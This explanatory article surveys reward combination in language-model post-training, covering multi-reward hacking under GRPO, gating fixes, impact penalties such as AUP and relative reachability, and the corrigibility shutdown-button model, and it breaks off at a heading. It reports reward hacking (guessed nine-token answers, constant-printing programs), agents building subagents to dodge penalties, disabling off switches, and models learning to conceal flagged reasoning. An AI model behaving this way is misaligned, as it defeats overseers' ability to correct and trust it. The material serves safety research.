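Developers who train language models also add other rewards to the main one. In post-training, the stage after pretraining, the main reward for a mathematics problem is typically 1 if the final answer matches the known one, and for a programming problem 1 if the program passes its tests. A format reward goes to answers laid out so that a checking program can find the result. Length rewards encourage short answers, because every extra word takes time and money to generate. Other rewards cover style and the speed of the programs a model writes. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) explains that no single signal covers everything developers want, so they combine several into the one number that the training algorithm needs.

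Li and colleagues find that combining rewards can ruin the main objective, even when that objective is one of the terms and the other terms measure something desirable. They call this failure multi-reward hacking. Below, R is the reward for correctness and W is the extra reward.

### How GRPO turns a sum into an update

A common training algorithm is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, often eight, and the algorithm adds up the rewards of each. An answer's advantage is

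(its total − the group's mean total) / the standard deviation of the group's totals.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The objective in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) also limits the size of each update and subtracts a KL penalty. If all the answers in a group have the same total, every advantage is zero.

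The table gives the advantages for two groups of eight attempts at a mathematics problem, with R = 1 for a correct answer and W = 1 for a short one.

| Group | Reward | Correct, long | Wrong, short | Wrong, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct and long, 3 wrong and short, 3 wrong and long | R + W | 0.77 | 0.77 | −1.29 |
| The same | R + 0.1W | 1.72 | −0.45 | −0.70 |
| 3 wrong and short, 5 wrong and long | R + W | – | 1.29 | −0.77 |
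| The same | R + 0.1W | – | 1.29 | −0.77 |

With equal weights, training reinforces a correct solution and a wrong guess by the same amount. A weight of 0.1 fixes this in the first group, where the guesses now become less likely. In the second group, where no response solved the problem, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight, so even a weight of 0.001 would reinforce short guesses just as strongly.

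### A model with two rewards

To find out where such updates lead, Li and colleagues analyse a model with one prompt and three actions. The auxiliary action, such as a short guess that is occasionally right, always earns W and also earns R with probability η, which they call the compatibility of the two rewards. The primary action, such as working the problem through, earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise it earns R alone with probability ρ, which they call the primary success rate, and nothing if it fails. The null action earns nothing.

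With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the two useful actions compare as follows:

| Action | Both rewards | W only | R only | Neither | Expected R | Expected W | R + W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Primary | 10% | 0% | 81% | 9% | 0.91 | 0.10 | 1.01 |

The primary action is right 91% of the time but still has the lower total. The gap between the totals is (1 − η)(1 − ρ) = 0.09, so it disappears only if η or ρ reaches 1. Both actions are on the Pareto front, but maximizing the sum selects the wrong one.

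Li and colleagues prove that if η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO drives the probability of the auxiliary action towards 1 from any starting policy. This holds for every symmetric rule for combining the rewards, meaning one that gives the same result if R and W are swapped, as long as the rule gives a higher value for one reward than for none and at least as high a value for two as for one. The theorem describes the average update at each step and ignores the randomness of sampling.

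The proof compares the two actions using the same random draws. With probability η, both actions earn both rewards. Otherwise the auxiliary action earns one reward, and the primary action earns one with probability ρ and none the rest of the time. The auxiliary action's total is therefore never lower than the primary action's and is sometimes higher. If the other attempts in the group stay fixed, a higher total never means a lower advantage, so the auxiliary action has the higher average advantage under every policy. Training first eliminates the null action and then replaces the primary action with the auxiliary one.

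The primary action can become more common for a while, because GRPO reinforces an action more when the model samples it more often. In one calculation with the numbers above, the policy started at 45% primary, 5% auxiliary and 50% null. The primary action's share rose at first, but the auxiliary action later took over, reaching 99% after about 10,000 updates. If developers value correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, the true reward rises early on and later falls towards 0.19, whereas the primary action alone would have given 0.83. Under other settings the auxiliary action needs a million updates to take over, so the theorem does not imply that this will happen in a training run of ordinary length.

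The result also depends on the assumption that W is certain when pursued. If correctness were the certain reward and brevity the uncertain one, the same argument would favour correctness. The outcome is not always a failure, either. If the true reward is aR + bW with a larger than b, the auxiliary action is worse only when ρa is greater than b. With ρ = 0.9, for example, guessing would be the better choice for someone who valued brevity 95% as much as a correct answer.

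### What happened in training

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters and Llama models with 3 and 8 billion. The main reward was always correctness, and they invented four extra ones:

- "Brief" goes to answers of fewer than 200 tokens, with other limits for the Llama models and the largest Qwen model.
- "Negative" goes to answers whose final number is negative, which only about 5% of the true answers are.
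- "Fast" goes to programs that run in under 60 milliseconds.
- "No-op" goes to programs that finish in under 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did.

A developer might well want brevity or speed. The negative and no-op rewards imitate a faulty grader.

The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's results on mathematics after 500 training steps. Pass@4 is the share of problems the model solves in at least one of four attempts.

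| Training reward | Brief: pass@4 | Brief: mean tokens | Brief: correct and short | Negative: pass@4 | Negative: negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% | 0.076 | 0.5% |
| R only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% | 0.634 | 3.9% |
| R + W | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% | 0.041 | 100% |
| 0.9R + 0.1W | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% | 0.616 | 4.1% |
| The lower of R and W | 0.219 | 9 | 20.5% | 0.051 | 76.1% |
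| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 | 20.2% | 0.021 | 100% |
| Gated | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% | 0.632 | 4.1% |

(MO-GRPO and the gate come up below.)

When the rewards, including one for brevity, were simply added together, the model stopped reasoning and wrote a nine-token answer template containing a guessed number. A smaller model trained this way answered 1 when asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, but the correct answer is 4. Allowing four attempts instead of one raised the share of problems solved only from 0.207 to 0.220, so the model must have been making much the same guess each time.

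The guesses were still correct more often than the untrained model's answers. The untrained model averaged 497 tokens per answer under a limit of 512, so it presumably ran out of room on most problems. A developer who compared the trained model only with the untrained one would have seen both rewards go up, and would have needed to compare it with a model trained on correctness alone to see the damage.

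With the negative reward, the smaller Qwen model learned to attach a negative number to a sentence of pseudo-reasoning. On programming problems, it printed a constant without reading the input. The 4-billion-parameter model had a pass@4 of 0.459 before training. Adding the speed reward lowered its pass@4 after training from 0.593 to 0.350, and adding the no-op reward lowered it to 0.108.

Several familiar safeguards did little. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 did not stop the collapse, while a weight of 1 stopped nearly all learning. Another method raised the weight on W when fewer than half the answers earned it and lowered it when more than half did. (The section "Priorities and constraints in place of a weighted sum" covers such constraints.) Once more than half the answers earned W, its weight fell to zero within about twenty steps. The rest of the run rewarded correctness alone, yet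 the model kept guessing, presumably because it no longer wrote any worked solutions for the training to reinforce.

The failure varied by model and reward. With the negative reward, the 30-billion-parameter model kept pace with correctness-only training for most of the run, then fell to 4.4% accuracy, compared with 70.8% for the correctness-only model. With the brevity reward, its accuracy fluctuated and ended at 57.9%. The larger Llama model, trained on the plain sum of the correctness and brevity rewards, learned to reason within its 128-token limit, and its accuracy stayed well above guessing. The all-or-nothing brevity reward may have worsened the failure, since a nine-token guess received the same brevity reward as a solution just under the limit.

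### Why a small weight is not a dependable fix

In the table, a weight of 0.1 saved the model from the negative reward but not from the brevity reward. The two-reward model gives some idea why. The following derivation is not a quotation from the paper, though it uses only the paper's assumptions. If the reward is R + λW, the auxiliary action's expected total is η + λ, and the primary action's is η + (1 − η)ρ + λη. The auxiliary action has the higher total when

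λ(1 − η) > (1 − η)ρ, that is, when λ > ρ.

So the highest safe weight is the primary success rate, regardless of compatibility. Training sets contain both problems that the model solves nine times in ten, where any weight below 0.9 is safe, and problems that it solves one time in twenty, where the weight has to be below 0.05.

Li and colleagues find the same threshold for algorithms that do not divide by the standard deviation. For GRPO itself they computed the thresholds numerically, with η = 0 and groups of eight. They depend on where training starts:

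| ρ | Threshold from expected totals | GRPO, starting at 85% primary | GRPO, starting at 60% auxiliary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | none found |

GRPO tolerates larger weights than the simple rule on easy problems and smaller ones on hard problems. "None found" means that even a weight of 0.001 led to the auxiliary action. Such a small weight can have this effect because the weight cancels out, as in the second group of attempts above. At ρ = 0.05, eight careful attempts all fail about two times in three, and in those groups any short guess gets full credit.

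This may explain their finding that a weight can be safe for one size of model and fail for another. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 make λ about 0.11. With the negative reward, the 4-billion-parameter model kept its accuracy at that weight, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model ended with 99.9% negative answers and a pass@4 of 0.040. If more of the problems are hard for the smaller model, more of them have a ρ below the threshold, so the same weight is too large for it.

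The accuracy figures only partly support this explanation. After training on correctness alone, the smaller model answered 31% correctly and the larger one 50%. Before training, however, the smaller model was slightly ahead, 6.8% to 4.8%. The speed at which its success rate rose may have protected the larger model. The two-reward model leaves this out because it keeps ρ fixed.

On the smaller model, Li and colleagues also tried weights of up to 0.5 on the negative reward. Every run ended with nearly all answers negative, though this took longer at lower weights.

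### Rewarding brevity only in correct answers

The remedy that Li and colleagues propose, trust-anchored gating, treats one reward as the anchor and pays the others only when an answer earns it. With correctness as the anchor and a positive gate weight g, the reward is

R × (1 + gW) / (1 + g).

At g = 1, a wrong answer gets 0 regardless of length, a correct long answer gets 0.5, and a correct short one gets 1. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the expected reward is 0.505 for the primary action and 0.1 for the auxiliary action. A second theorem states that GRPO converges on the primary action from any starting point and for any positive g, if ρ > 0 and η < 1.

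If the reward is the lower of R and W, a wrong answer still gets zero, but so does a correct long answer. In the two-reward model, careful work and guessing then have the same expected reward, 0.1.

In the experiments, the gate shortened the Qwen models' answers with little loss of accuracy. With the brevity reward, the 4-billion-parameter model reached a pass@4 of 0.581, compared with 0.220 for plain addition and 0.634 for correctness alone, and its answers were 44% shorter than under correctness alone. Its programs became slightly faster with no loss of accuracy. The brevity reward lowered accuracy more on the Llama models, to 66% and 63%, compared with 77% for both under correctness alone. The value of g had little effect. For values between 0.25 and 4, the smaller Qwen model's accuracy stayed between 25% and 28%, compared with 31% without a brevity reward.

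#### Choosing the anchor

Li and colleagues choose the anchor reward by testing each candidate. They train a copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps and pick the reward whose copy moved least from the original model. They measure this movement as the KL divergence from the original model, averaged over the copy's own answers and divided by their length. They reason that a reward with a shortcut pulls the model towards behaviour it almost never showed before, such as giving one fixed answer to everything. The rarer that behaviour was in the original model, the larger this divergence is. The opposite KL divergence, averaged over the original model's answers, would hardly be affected, because those answers almost never include the new behaviour.

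The test picked correctness every time on both smaller Qwen models. The copies trained on an extra reward moved 2.8 to 23 times as far. But a developer would have picked correctness anyway, so these experiments do not show how well the test works when people are unsure.

Choosing the reward whose trained copy moves least as the anchor could fail in at least two ways. First, in the two-reward model, the distance a fully trained copy moves depends only on how rare its preferred action was at the start. If the original model already guesses often, training it to guess moves it very little, and brevity could become the anchor. Second, almost no answer may earn one of the rewards. A copy trained on that reward stays where it was, because it learns nothing from groups in which every total is zero. The reward then becomes the anchor, and the gate would withhold nearly all credit for the others.

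Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small movement does not guarantee that a reward reflects what people want, and that their method does not handle cases where several objectives deserve priority. Any flaw in the anchor also affects the gate, so gating on tests will not help if a program can pass them by cheating. Adding a penalty for suspicious reasoning is risky, because penalizing such reasoning when it is visible can teach the model to conceal it.

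### The same pattern in other projects

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about training runs that went wrong, describes a search agent trained on a reward that summed five terms. One was F1, which measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. The other four concerned its behaviour: whether it based its answers on evidence, how much it searched, whether it repeated itself and whether its actions were valid.

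The book's timeline shows reward and accuracy diverging by step 1000, although Verma places the split at step 1302. Exact matches with the right answer fell from about 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9% at step 1000, while the training score rose to about 0.50. By step 1302, the answers had grown uncontrollably long and the run collapsed. Verma suspected the length limit and doubled it, but the run collapsed again.

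Verma also arrived independently at a gate, which multiplies the behaviour terms by F1 × sigmoid(F1), where the sigmoid is an S-shaped function. This multiplier is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. A likely benefit is that nearly right answers get partial credit. Verma argues that the smooth curve keeps the reward differentiable, but that can hardly be why the gate works, since GRPO never differentiates the reward.

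The book also gives evidence for extra rewards. An agent trained on F1 alone made one pointless search after another, and its training collapsed by about step 600. Verma also warns that a gate doesn't help when the model almost never succeeds, because the gate then stays shut and the behaviour terms have no effect. All this evidence comes from one project, and Verma acknowledges that several of the comparisons never finished.

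Evidence from code generation is more mixed. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained two diffusion language models, which write a program by repeatedly filling in and revising masked text. They combined a reward for passing tests with rewards for format, valid syntax, a good score from an automatic code checker and similarity to a reference solution. The format and syntax rewards quickly rose to near their maximum, while the test reward stayed low and noisy. Most of the increase in total reward therefore came from the easy goals of format and syntax, an effect Ouyang and colleagues call reward dominance.

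Adding terms to the test-based reward lowered one model's accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a hard set of programming problems. That model, DiffuCoder, fell from 14.9% to between 8.4% and 10.8%. The other model, Dream-Coder, improved from 3.6% to as much as 11.1%. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that extra rewards interfere when tests already give a useful signal and help when they do not.

Multi-reward hacking does not explain DiffuCoder's loss very well. A program that passes its tests also has valid syntax and a readable format, so the model never has to give up one reward to get the other. Once every attempt in a group earns the format point, that term no longer varies, so it has no influence on the update, however much of the total it makes up. The harm may have occurred early in training, before the easy rewards levelled off, or it may be partly noise, since the experiments used a single random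 seed. Oddly, DiffuCoder also did better on HumanEval, an easier set of problems, with the format reward alone (65.2%) than with the test reward alone (53.9%) or the two together (48.0%).

Fu and Liu report that adding two rewards together did no harm. They trained models to translate instructions such as "jump twice and turn left" into sequences of actions, with one reward for using the right actions and another for the right pattern of repetition, weighted 0.1 and 0.2. The results were about as good as with a single reward for an exact match. The summed reward has a loophole. Going by its definitions, turning left twice and then jumping would get full marks for that instruction, because it uses the same two actions in the same pattern. But a model that already tends to answer correctly has nothing to gain from the loophole, because the correct answer also gets full marks. In the brevity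 experiments, by contrast, a long correct solution lost the whole of W.

### Normalising each reward separately

Another family of methods puts the rewards on a common scale before adding them. MO-GRPO computes a separate advantage for each reward, using that reward's mean and standard deviation within the group, and then adds the advantages. NVIDIA's GDPO also normalises each reward before summing.

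The findings about these methods conflict. MO-GRPO was introduced as a way to mitigate reward hacking, but in experiments by Li and colleagues it collapsed in the same way as the plain sum, on both mathematics and programming. Verma titles a chapter on GDPO "The Per-Channel Idea That Failed".

Part of the explanation may be that the experiments pose different problems. Separate normalisation corrects a difference in scale, and Li and colleagues' rewards were all 0 or 1, so there was little to correct. It also has a side effect, which shows up in two more groups of eight:

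| Group | Method | Correct, long | Wrong, short | Wrong, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 correct and long, 1 wrong and short, 3 wrong and long | Plain sum | 0.77 | 0.77 | −1.29 |
| The same | MO-GRPO | 0.62 | 1.65 | −1.38 |
| 1 correct and long, 4 wrong and short, 3 wrong and long | Plain sum | 0.77 | 0.77 | −1.29 |
| The same | MO-GRPO | 1.65 | 0.62 | −1.38 |

In these groups, MO-GRPO gives more credit to whichever reward fewer attempts earned. That helps when correct answers are rare. But when a model already solves most problems, the first short guess to appear gets more than twice the credit of a correct solution. The relative weight of correctness and brevity thus depends on which attempts are in the group, much as the cleaning robot's rescaled weights depended on whether the designer had counted a flood.

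Li and colleagues' theorem does not cover MO-GRPO, so they calculated its behaviour in the two-reward model. With ρ = 0.9 and groups of eight, a policy that nearly always takes the primary action is unstable if η is below 0.18, because rare guesses then get enough credit to become more common. Above 0.18 such a policy is stable, but a policy that guesses too often at the start can still end up guessing every time.

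## Penalties on side effects

The extra rewards so far each named something that the designer had thought of. A term for a standing table gives the cleaning robot no reason to spare a lamp that nobody mentioned, and no designer can list everything a robot might break. Several researchers have therefore proposed subtracting a general measure of how much the agent changes the world:

U = R − λ × impact.

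A side-effect penalty depends on what the agent does to its surroundings, unlike a KL penalty. Yudkowsky's limited systems, which would cause only the effects their operators had approved, would also need some measure of this kind.

### Low impact as a general goal

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, compare the world in which a signal switches the AI on with the world in which the signal fails and the AI never starts. One of their measures uses a huge list of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing prices in Shanghai. If V stands for a complete set of answers, the impact is the largest value, over all V, of

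|P(V if the AI is on) − P(V if the AI is off)|.

The facts don't have to be important in themselves. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that if the penalty covers billions of them, an AI could not gain much power without affecting some. Comparing probabilities also avoids penalizing the AI for unpredictable effects. For example, if the AI makes breakfast for a fickle voter who then decides a close election, the winner may change, but nobody could have predicted in which direction.

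However, the formula can miss a large change. Suppose the world without the AI could produce any of a million sets of answers with equal probability, and the AI replaces them with a different million. The largest difference in probability is only one in a million, even though none of the original sets can still occur. Adding up the differences would catch this case. Armstrong and Levinstein present the formula as only one option.

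They consider setting the penalty's weight, λ, by starting with a value so large that the AI does nothing and lowering it until the AI first achieves something. They doubt that this is safe. A million small reductions might leave the AI idle, and the next might move λ straight past the useful range and make the AI dangerous. There may also be no useful range, because if news that the AI had done anything would affect research and economic policy, every useful act would have a large impact.

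### Reachable states and attainable goals

Later measures look at what the agent could still do after it has acted. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the current state s with a baseline state b. In a predictable world, let Reach(s, x) be 1 if the agent can get from s to x, and 0 if it can't. A discounted version gives lower values to states that take longer to reach. Relative reachability is the average loss over all N states:

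impact = (1/N) × Σ max(Reach(b, x) − Reach(s, x), 0).

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect under the i-th function if it took action a in state s and then did as well as possible. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), uses

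impact = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, do nothing).

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes changes in an agent's ability to achieve other goals. The reasoning is that a broken machine gets in the way of many goals, probably including the one the designer intended but didn't write down. AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. Otherwise an agent facing shutdown could disable its off switch without penalty, since staying on only increases what it can achieve.

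### A box in a corner

Krakovna and colleagues tested their measure on a grid where a box blocks the robot's way. The robot gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move. It can push the box but not pull it. The following grid is of the same kind, with R for the robot, B for the box, G for the goal and # for walls:

```
######
# R###
# B  #
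##   #
### G#
######
```

The shortest route takes five moves and begins by pushing the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently. The other route takes seven moves because the robot goes around to the left of the box and pushes it to the right, where the robot can still push it back.

A state is a combination of a robot position and a box position. A hand count that ignores the episode ending at the goal gives 60 states that the robot can reach at the start, 47 after it pushes the box to the right, and only 10 after it pushes the box into the corner. If the relative reachability penalty is applied once, it is therefore 13/60 (0.22) for the push to the right and 50/60 (0.83) for the push into the corner.

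| λ | Into the corner | To the right | Stay put | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.2 | 42.8 | 0 | Into the corner |
| 30 | 20.0 | 36.5 | 0 | To the right |
| 300 | −205.0 | −22.0 | 0 | Stay put |

The robot chooses the careful route for any λ between about 3.2 and 198, so someone who started with a high λ and gradually lowered it would easily find that route. But if the careful route were so long that it earned only 10 points, the robot would stay put at any λ above 54 and push the box into the corner at any λ below 54. The careful route would then lie in a dent, like outcome D in the litter and plants example, and the robot would not choose it at any λ, even if λ were lowered in smaller steps.

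Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) also warn in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that, as the penalty weight λ is tuned, an agent may jump from inaction to unsafe behaviour. One of their examples is an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste. The penalty favours a reaction that produces a little poison over one that produces a lot of oxygen, because it measures the amount of change rather than the harm. A high λ therefore closes the plant, while a low λ risks the poison.

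A simpler measure than relative reachability depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state. It can't after either push, so both have an impact of 1, and the robot never prefers the careful route. In the experiments, this measure led the robot to choose the push into the corner with every baseline, while relative reachability and a version of attainable utility came close to the best possible score.

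### What to compare the world with

A penalty measured from the starting state, the obvious baseline, also counts changes the agent didn't cause. In Krakovna and colleagues' Sushi environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person, who eats it. The robot can reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it touches the dish. An eaten dish counts as a loss relative to the starting state, so the robot takes the sushi off the belt to avoid the penalty.

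Measuring impact against a world where the agent did nothing from the start removes this incentive but can create another, to undo a result after being rewarded for it, which researchers call offsetting. In the Vase environment, the robot gets 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as an impact for the rest of the episode. If the penalty is 1 point per step, a robot that leaves the vase safe for 15 more steps keeps 35 points, while one that puts it straight back on the belt keeps nearly 50.

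Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. The robot is penalized once for moving the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. However, comparing only the immediate results would miss delayed effects. When the robot puts a vase on a belt, the vase is still intact, and by the time it falls, its fall is part of the baseline. Both groups therefore simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing after the action.

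Krakovna and colleagues trained a simple learning agent for 10,000 episodes with each combination of measure and baseline. They scored its behaviour from 0 (unwanted) to 1 (best). Without any penalty, the agent scored 0.8 on Sushi and 0.98 on Vase, so both environments mainly test whether a penalty makes behaviour worse. Relative reachability scored 0 on Sushi with the starting-state baseline, and its discounted version scored 0 on Vase with the inaction baseline. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability did well on both. The researchers chose each λ using the hidden score, which a designer in a real office would not have.

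The stepwise baseline also has problems. Krakovna and colleagues point out that doing nothing on a winding road means a crash, which would spill any coffee in the car, so a driving agent would receive no penalty for spilling the coffee itself. Lindner and colleagues discuss a robot that opens the front door to go shopping, which lets in wind that will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door. The robot is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes it afterward. The penalty therefore gives it no reason to close the door, even though offsetting would be desirable here.

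One proposed fix is to allow offsetting but keep rewarding the agent for as long as its task remains done. Lindner and colleagues object that this gives the agent a new reason to resist being switched off. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) replaces the penalty with a bonus for remaining able to do other tasks later, and reports that this creates no incentive to interfere with changes other people make. It leaves environments with random events to future work.

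Chaotic environments can make an agent do nothing. If every movement eventually alters the weather, every action differs greatly from inaction. Lowering λ far enough for the agent to move may also let it cause a hurricane. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein did, but in 2021 they knew of no working method for doing this.

### Five tests of AUP

Turner and colleagues compared AUP with several variants in five small gridworlds. The agent had up to 20 steps and earned 1 point for its task. The researchers also recorded a hidden penalty of 2 points if it caused the side effect in question:

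- Options: wedging a crate in a corner.
- Damage: bumping into a person who is walking about.
- Correction: disabling the off switch.
- Offset: rescuing a vase and then putting it back on the belt.
- Interference: stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with a model of the world | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
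| AUP without look-ahead | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, counting only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The off switch shows why looking ahead matters. Suppose an auxiliary function gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250 points, and doing nothing now is worth 249 because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The measured difference is 1, but the real difference between staying on and shutting down is nearly 250.

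The default penalty weight λ was 0.67, with 30 random auxiliary functions, though five were enough in the crate environment. Reaching the goal ends the episode and removes any chance of auxiliary reward, so the impact of finishing is always 1. The agent therefore gets 1 − λ for completing its task, and it never completes the task when λ is above 1.

These results support AUP's design choices more than the idea of attainable utility itself. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains as well as losses. AUP is more practical because it needs only a few value functions, whereas relative reachability compares every pair of states.

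### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, which is played on a grid of living and dead cells. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell dies unless it has two or three living neighbours. The agent earns points by building patterns in marked places or removing red cells. Green patterns earn nothing and are easy to destroy. Some levels also have spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

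The measure of side effects compares the cells at the end of a level with what would have happened without the agent. Training used a much cruder penalty of λ for each cell that differs from its starting state. The agents were tested on 100 levels of each kind, ten times per level.

| Task | λ | Share of possible points | Damage to green cells | Disruption of yellow cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 0 | 48% | 0.35 | – |
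| Building | 1 | 42% | 0.21 | – |
| Building | 2 | 27% | 0.13 | – |
| Removing, with spawners | 0 | 76% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Removing, with spawners | 0.5 | 70% | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| Removing, with spawners | 1.5 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.11 |

In the levels without spawners, a higher penalty weight makes the agent do less damage but also earn fewer points. In the levels with spawners, a weight of 0.5 makes the agent destroy the new yellow growth to restore the starting state, much as the other robot removed the sushi. At a weight of 1.5, the agent hardly does anything.

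Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, 2020) then tested AUP on SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward. They let an agent act at random, trained a network to compress each observation into one number, and used that number as the auxiliary reward. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without the penalty.

| Task | Points | Side effects |
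|---|---|---|
| Building, easy levels | higher | 28% |
| Building, more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Building, with spawners | 111% | 39% |
| Removing, easy levels | about equal | about 75% |

Surprisingly, the AUP penalty raised the number of points. Turner and colleagues suspect that it also works as a shaping reward, which speeds up learning. The crude starting-state penalty protected green cells better than AUP on the removal levels and the crowded building levels, but agents trained with it usually earned no points on levels with spawners.

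The researchers raised λ from 0.001 to 0.1 during training, rather than lowering it from a high value, because an agent that faces a large penalty too soon learns to do nothing. When the final value was well above 0.5, the agent stopped moving. They also found that four or eight auxiliary rewards worked poorly, the reverse of what they had seen in the small gridworlds, and they could not explain why. In the main comparison, each agent was trained on eight levels and tested on the same eight. The results are good evidence that AUP can work outside small gridworlds, but weaker evidence that it would work in an unfamiliar environment.

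### Larger models and agents

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) still describes impact measures as limited to relatively simple environments such as gridworlds. Computing these measures requires knowing the state of the world, and an agent on the open internet sees only a small part of it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the stepwise inaction baseline but penalises only changes for the worse. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP by letting any scoring function replace the Q-values. It also adjusts λ while the agent runs, which gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur, though only for what the designer counts as a violation.

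In two experiments, researchers penalised language-model agents for harms specified in advance, so the experiments test penalties but not general impact measures. *RLVP* (2026) gave agents system-administration and customer-service tasks with rules such as reading a record before changing it. Agents trained only on success learned the tasks but broke the rules. Adding a penalty for violations brought violations close to zero and kept success high. On a harder benchmark, the penalty cut harmful actions to about a sixth. But the 4-billion-parameter model rarely solved that benchmark with or without the penalty, so the result doesn't show that it could do the work safely.

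In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents could do each other favours that sometimes damaged an absent team's work. Among favours set up as traps, a penalty for such damage cut the harmful share from 43.9% to 24.1%. Agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5% instead of 77.5%, and the success rate of agents asking for help fell by the same amount. Automatic reports of errors caused by earlier favours seemed to let agents keep helping in safer ways.

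### Building a second agent

Agents can have a large combined effect even if each one's effect counts as small. Armstrong and Levinstein deliberately use this in a plan to deflect an asteroid with a laser. One AI calculates the horizontal aim and another the vertical. Each AI's objective counts only the case where the other is off, in which the laser would miss and change nothing. Because both are actually on, the laser hits the asteroid.

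An agent might exploit the same gap against its designers' wishes. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* argues that an agent can undermine penalties such as AUP by building another agent. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* describes how this works under the stepwise baseline. Once the second agent exists, the first does nothing at every step. Its behaviour then matches the baseline, so it receives no penalty while the second agent pursues R without restraint.

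Defenders of the penalties reply that building the second agent is itself an action. If the simulation runs far enough ahead, it includes everything the second agent will do, and the first agent is penalized for it when it builds the second. Armstrong, in comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, answers that this works only if the penalty for building exceeds the penalty for not building. The formulas partly support his objection. Krakovna and colleagues' version averages over future steps, and relative reachability never exceeds 1, so the penalty for building the second agent is at most λ. An agent that does the work itself can be penalized again at every step, at least under the discounted measure. A special rule against second agents would need a general definition of a second agent, which Armstrong thinks may be impossible.

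The inaction baseline resists this trick better, because the world used for comparison contains no second agent. A measure based on facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, counts the second agent's effects like any others. AUP instead measures what the first agent could achieve. The first agent could build a powerful helper that serves R but refuses to help with any auxiliary goal, which would leave the first agent's measured abilities unchanged. A penalty for losing abilities still works in this case, but the first agent avoids the penalty for gaining them, which AUP includes to stop agents from becoming too powerful to correct. The experiments have little bearing on this dispute, since the agents in the gridworlds could only move or wait.

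## Compensation terms for shutdown

In the gridworlds, AUP protected the off switch only because disabling it changes what an agent can achieve. A designer can also write the switch into the utility function itself. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, analyse a small model of this. The robot takes an action, people press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the robot takes a final action. R is its normal utility, and W is a utility that rewards shutting down:

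- U = R if nobody presses the button
- U = W if somebody presses it.

This is a composite utility function in which the button sets the weights. R has a weight of 1 and W a weight of 0 until someone presses, and then the weights swap. Soares and colleagues want the agent to meet five requirements:

- It shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It does not try to prevent a press.
- It does not try to cause a press.
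- It builds other agents only if they obey the button too.
- Otherwise, it maximises R.

A weak robot can meet all five requirements with a few lines of code. They become hard to meet when an agent could disable that code, talk people out of pressing the button, or build helpers that have no button. Soares and colleagues use the button as a simple model of correction in general, and don't expect anyone to fit one to real agents.

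### Why a fixed value for shutdown fails

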